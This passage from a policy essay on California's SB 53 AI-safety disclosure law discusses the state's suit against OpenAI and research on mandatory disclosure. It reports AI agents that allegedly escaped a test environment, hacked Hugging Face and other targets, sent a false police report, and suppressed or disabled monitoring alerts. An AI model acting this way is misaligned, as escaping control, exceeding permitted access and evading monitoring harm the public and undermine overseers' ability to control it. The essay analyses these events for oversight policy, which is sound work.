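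The groups open their complaint with the July attack on Hugging Face and several other incidents. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the developers cannot reliably control such systems and have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. The opening mentions neither SB 53 nor any published framework.

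The developers will presumably answer that their frameworks are such plans. But once a company relies on its framework in court, the plaintiffs can ask what the vague parts mean and whether staff followed the rest.

Much of the groups' early argument consists of the companies' own warnings. Platkin LLP quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, which warns that the entire insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Seeing such statements used this way, a cautious lawyer might advise executives to talk less about danger. SB 53 only partly counters that incentive, because it penalises a company for misleading people about a risk but not for declining to give interviews.

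Although the groups cannot collect SB 53's civil penalty, the Unfair Competition Law might let private plaintiffs enforce the act indirectly. Under that law, a business practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs to borrow the requirements of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. A group could argue that breaking a published framework is an unlawful practice and ask a judge to order the developer to follow the framework.

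The act reserves only the civil penalty for the Attorney General, and it preserves remedies under existing law. The groups would therefore have the better argument if a developer objected that the Legislature chose the Attorney General as the act's only enforcer.

They would also have to show that they had lost money or property because of the practice. This requirement was a serious obstacle for campaign groups until the California Supreme Court eased it in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The court held that an organisation can qualify if it diverts resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, although money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

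### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and adds a public nuisance claim. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

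The caption and opening paragraphs do not cite SB 53 or refer to a published framework, but the state's accusations resemble violations of the act's two main rules. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled customers and the public. The state could also use SB 53 to support its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because an unlawful practice under that law can include a breach of another statute.

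A claim that OpenAI broke its legal framework would depend on the FGF, which it had published less than two months before the attack. The FGF describes isolation and monitoring in general terms, so OpenAI could argue that it had both in place and that they failed. Bonta would need to show that what OpenAI did fell short of the description, for example because nobody was watching the agents that escaped.

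The claim about misleading statements looks more promising. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of "constant oversight" during experimental testing. If OpenAI told the public that all such testing was constantly monitored, its August announcement of wider monitoring would be good evidence against it. The exact wording would matter a great deal, because a statement that OpenAI "monitors its models" could be true even if the monitoring had gaps.

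Bonta also has reason to prefer the older laws for their remedies. Under SB 53, the only remedy for breaking a framework is a civil penalty. In this case, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A court could therefore impose specific safeguards on OpenAI, which SB 53 leaves the company to choose.

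The total civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would depend on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. At that rate, one defendant would owe $1 million for a misleading statement that reached 400 people, and OpenAI has far more customers than that.

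The nuisance claim depends on danger to the public, not on what OpenAI promised. The state has to show that the company's conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people, and it argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Such a claim would let the state pursue a developer whose framework was too vague to violate, but a judge would have to decide how much danger is too much, the kind of decision SB 53 largely avoids.

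OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The fact that other companies have the same problem could help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were reasonable for the industry. That argument matters more to the claims of unfairness and nuisance, because it would not excuse a false statement.

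### Incidents that the state may never hear about

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so it may not have required OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more losses of control that the state describes.

The definition does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and one later disclosure comes closer to that. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in the complaint that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this by deceiving OpenAI, and the risk was serious enough, the company had to report it to the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

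The Attorney General has also struggled to get information from OpenAI, which his office served with subpoenas in the autumn. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to.

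This dispute bears on whether California can enforce a framework. Anyone can read OpenAI's promises, but the records that would show whether it kept them are inside the company. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

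## What research on mandatory disclosure suggests

Lawsuits over AI safety are slow and rare, so a published framework has to influence companies mostly in other ways. Outsiders may read it and respond, or a company may behave better because it has to write and defend it. It is too early to assess how laws such as SB 53 affect developers' practices or the risks themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers have studied older disclosure laws for decades, but they disagree about how often such laws work.

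### Two accounts of disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They reviewed studies of how well mandatory disclosure laws work in practice and concluded that the laws generally fail because they rest on false assumptions about how people make decisions. Few borrowers study their loan terms, and few patients weigh up every treatment on a consent form.

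They argue that mandatory disclosure succeeds only through a long series of unlikely achievements. Lawmakers must ask for the right facts, companies must assemble and present them honestly, and readers must find, understand and use them. If a law depended on five such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). They also argue that disclosure can drive out better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

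In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen policies and came to a more hopeful view, although they too had started as sceptics. They describe a cycle in which a law makes a company disclose new information, users act on it, and the company notices and changes its behaviour. The cycle works when the information becomes "embedded" in the routine decisions of both users and companies. For example, investors look at earnings before they buy shares, and managers watch the share price because it affects the cost of raising money and often their own pay.

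The law that makes American employers give 60 days' notice before closing a plant is at the other extreme. Employers decide long before they have to announce the closure, so the public response usually comes too late to change anything. Of eight policies that Fung and colleagues examined closely, only corporate financial reporting and restaurant hygiene grades had become highly embedded in companies' decisions.

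Both accounts describe disclosure as a series of steps that can easily fail, but they disagree about how often it works and whether better design can fix it.

Some disclosures under SB 53 can also come too late, when outsiders can criticise a decision but have little chance to influence it. A developer can publish a transparency report on the day it releases a model, and after changing its framework it has 30 days to publish the change. The framework itself comes early enough for readers to object to a weak threshold before any model reaches it.

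### The restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's hygiene grades were long the standard example of disclosure that works. From January 1998, restaurants there displayed a card with an A, B or C from the county's inspectors. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5% and that customers had begun to respond to hygiene. They also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20%, based on comparisons with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and with admissions for other digestive illnesses.

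Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading afterwards. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited that fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified.

But the fall may have had little to do with the grades. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had been declining since a peak in 1994. Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, they found almost the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared once they compared the county with the rest of Southern California and corrected the statistical model.

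Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in a paper also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state, but accepted that the difference was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The reanalysis does not prove that grades have no health benefit. In an earlier version of it, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned that the better research designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions.

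The reanalysis did not affect the findings on inspection scores and customers. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) say that a disclosure law has effects if it changes what people do, but is effective only if those changes serve the law's purpose. Los Angeles restaurants got better scores, which is an effect, but nobody has clearly shown that fewer people fell ill. Likewise, SB 53 has led developers to publish new documents, but that is not evidence that their models are safer.

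How information is presented can also change how people respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second.

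A safety framework is much harder to take in than a hygiene grade posted in a restaurant window. A company's purchasing staff are unlikely to read 20 pages on each AI supplier they consider, though they might notice a one-line rating on the form they use to choose one. Someone would first have to produce a rating that the staff trusted, and existing assessments of frameworks disagree about some companies.

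### Better numbers without less danger

Companies can also improve what they publish without reducing the danger. Since the 1980s, American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Fung, Weil and colleagues say it led manufacturers to cut their total releases. But some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic. Others reduced their releases only on paper, by changing their definitions or estimation methods.

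If a factory replaces 100,000 pounds of a listed solvent with 10,000 pounds of an unlisted chemical that is 20 times as toxic per pound, its reported releases of the solvent fall to zero while the total toxicity doubles. Even accurate figures misled people, because the inventory measured releases by weight. Journalists used those weights to call some factories the "worst" polluters, which encouraged companies to reduce weight instead of toxicity or people's exposure.

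Hospital report cards created a different temptation, which was to turn away very ill patients. New York and Pennsylvania published results for heart bypass surgery. According to a summary by Ho and colleagues, a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues concluded that report cards for heart surgery had left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. Suppose a hospital operates on 800 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 200 very ill ones, of whom 10% die. Its overall death rate is 3.6%. If it turns the very ill patients away, the rate falls to 2% even though its surgery is no better. A report card can adjust for how ill the patients are, but only as far as its data capture this.

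An AI developer could do similar things. It could replace a hard test with an easier one, much as a factory changes how it makes its estimates. It could also release only safer models and keep its most dangerous one for internal use. Its transparency reports would then look better even though the company was still using the most dangerous model.

### Changes made before anyone complained

Some organisations change their behaviour before readers react to what they disclose. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, report that some chemical companies began to cut pollution when they learned they would have to disclose it, before the press or public had reacted. They cite Bennear and Olmstead (2008), who found similar early responses among water suppliers required to report contaminants in drinking water, although Fung and colleagues had criticised those reports for lacking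 comparable measures. A poorly designed document may therefore still do some good if managers dislike what they would have to put in it.

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is one of the older laws closest in form to SB 53, which also makes companies describe their own procedures. It requires retailers and manufacturers to disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking in their supply chains. A company can publish a respectable standard without knowing what happens in its suppliers' factories. Counting the published statements would show how many companies comply with the disclosure law, but not whether fewer people do forced labour. A later federal law acts more directly by banning imports made with forced labour in China's Xinjiang region.

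The best evidence that writing about procedures can change behaviour comes from mutual funds. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026) describes research by Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker, who interviewed 20 professionals who had helped produce funds' disclosures. The interviewees admitted that few ordinary investors read a prospectus, the document that sets out a fund's strategy. But the prospectus gave the fund's lawyers the authority to insist that a manager who drifted from the published strategy return to it. The yearly update also made departments compare what the fund said with what it did.

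An AI company's safety staff could use a framework in the same way. If the sales team wants to release a model before the weapons tests are finished, the head of testing can point to the company's published promise to finish them 14 days before release, and the company's lawyers have a reason to support her.

There are two reasons for caution. Lytton and Tucker interviewed people who produce or oversee disclosures but did not measure whether investors lost less money. A company can also use a yearly review to close the gap between text and practice by weakening the text.

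### Comparable measures and verification

Together, these studies suggest that disclosure is most likely to work when readers can compare the results and act on them, someone checks the results, and poor performers face consequences. Safety frameworks are hard to compare. SB 53 gives every large developer the same ten headings, but each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. If one company's limit is 10 extra correct steps out of 40 and another relies on a panel of experts, a reader cannot tell which is stricter.

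Weil and colleagues advise policymakers to look for other tools when no agreed measures exist, when officials cannot communicate a risk clearly, or when an agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. Frontier AI arguably meets all three conditions, which is a serious objection to relying on publication alone. But a developer can hardly follow a safety procedure it has never written down, and publishing the procedure could help experts agree on measures.

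In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the older research to laws that make developers describe their training data. They point out that California's privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and that critics called the result "functionally useless". They recommend a common format and a single website for submissions. Both would also help with safety frameworks. California could go further and ask every developer to report results on a few shared tests, but let each set its own threshold.

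Verification is difficult even for simple facts that any laboratory can check, such as a food's vitamin content. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C, according to Shen and colleagues. Yet the two federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

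Inspectors do not fully solve the problem. According to the Transparency Policy Project, research by Daniel Ho, one of the scholars who reanalysed the Los Angeles data, found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer might face similar pressure to be lenient. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho argues for publishing the detailed inspection data so that outside experts can evaluate the system. For frameworks, this would mean publishing test methods and results along with the auditor's conclusion, except where they would help an attacker.

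Medical errors may be a closer comparison than restaurants. Fung, Weil and colleagues found that American states struggled to make hospitals disclose such errors because few people witnessed them and it took expert judgement to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Similarly, a handful of engineers may know about a failed safeguard at an AI company, and they may disagree about whether it was serious.

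### An audience that can act

Most members of the public can do little in response to a framework besides stop using a product or complain to a politician, but other readers have more specific powers.

| Reader | What the reader can do with a framework | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and attorneys general | Compare promises with conduct and seek or impose a penalty | The records are inside the company, and California receives no full framework |
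| Researchers | Track changes, compare companies and test released models | They cannot test most unreleased models |
| Journalists | Publicise a weak or broken promise | They may focus on a measure that says little about risk |
| Insurers | Charge more, demand better safeguards or refuse cover | They have few past losses from which to estimate a catastrophe |
| Investors | Question managers or sell their shares | A faster release may raise profits while others bear the risk |
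| Staff | Notice when practice departs from the text and report it | Reporting may damage their careers, and SB 53 protects only some of them |

Insurers are better able than most to check what a developer publishes. An insurer can ask to see test results before it offers cover, instead of relying on the public text, and it has a reason to check because it loses money if it believes a false answer. But a premium based on likely claims would leave out any harm above the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion.

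Researchers depend on others to act on their findings. Zhu could identify commitments that companies had dropped, but could not make any company restore one. A watchdog that alleges a breach has the same limitation, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. An intermediary's work affects a developer's decisions only if a customer, an investor or an attorney general takes it seriously.

Competitors could also help check safety claims, since they have the skill to test a rival's released model and a commercial reason to expose a false claim. American law lets a company sue a competitor whose deceptive statements harm it, and the juice maker POM Wonderful used that law to challenge Coca-Cola's claims about a pomegranate drink. An AI company that lost customers to a rival's false safety claims might do the same, though it would probably hesitate if its own framework contained claims it could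 not prove.

### A cost for poor performers

Disclosure creates market pressure only if customers can switch to a developer with better practices. Shen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of data disclosure, because nearly all leading developers may train on similar material. Customers who dislike vague safety commitments have the same problem, since vague wording is common even in the highest-scoring frameworks. A business might still prefer the developer with the best framework, but other developers would lose little business as long as their models were cheaper or more capable.

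Penalties can also push companies to disclose too much. After the United States required food labels to list sesame, companies reported it in more products because they were less likely to face a penalty for listing too much than for listing too little. An AI developer could likewise write that any of its models "may" pose any of the listed risks. That statement would be hard to call false, but it wouldn't help readers identify which model needed stronger safeguards.

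A good performer can lose more by disclosing precisely than a bad one loses by staying silent. Shen and colleagues note that a developer that fully describes its training data may expose itself to copyright or privacy claims, so breaking the disclosure law can look cheaper than complying. A developer deciding whether to report a failed safeguard faces a similar choice, unless courts reward candour when they set the penalty.

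### Documents written for experts

Defenders of framework laws can reply that much of this research concerns the wrong audience. Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their argument to laws that require one party to give another standard information to help with a choice, and they are mainly concerned with unsophisticated people dealing with experienced businesses. Someone who signs a mortgage may see such a form only a few times in a lifetime, while an official at the AI Office reads frameworks as part of the job. The fact that borrowers ignore loan documents is therefore almost no evidence about whether the official will read a framework.

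In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, legal studies professor Eric Orts argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach, because a duty to report can make a company examine itself and because securities disclosures, which professionals read, may work better than consumer forms. But he accepts that disclosure often fails and that lawmakers may choose it as a compromise when a stronger measure is too hard to pass. SB 53 fits that description fairly well, although it did not displace the stronger SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

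The reply fully answers the studies of people who don't read disclosures. It is much weaker against the studies of factories and hospitals, which examine what companies do when they choose how to measure themselves. Even a skilled reader cannot detect a reduction that exists only on paper if the company does not publish its method. Expert readers of a safety framework often have too little text, unlike borrowers, who have more than they can use.

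The mutual fund research supports the reply only if developers face a credible threat of legal action. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, disclosure disciplined the funds because the securities regulator could act against them and shareholders could sue. California has no inspectors who regularly compare a developer's conduct with its framework, though the November lawsuits may persuade developers' lawyers that the threat is real.

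Expert readers would also need different information than the public does. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what companies should reveal about models they use themselves. They propose four categories of information: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Their proposal covers public documents and private reports to regulators. A developer could therefore tell the public that a model writes code for the company's security systems, and give the regulator the test results and monitoring details, which the regulator's staff would need the expertise to understand.
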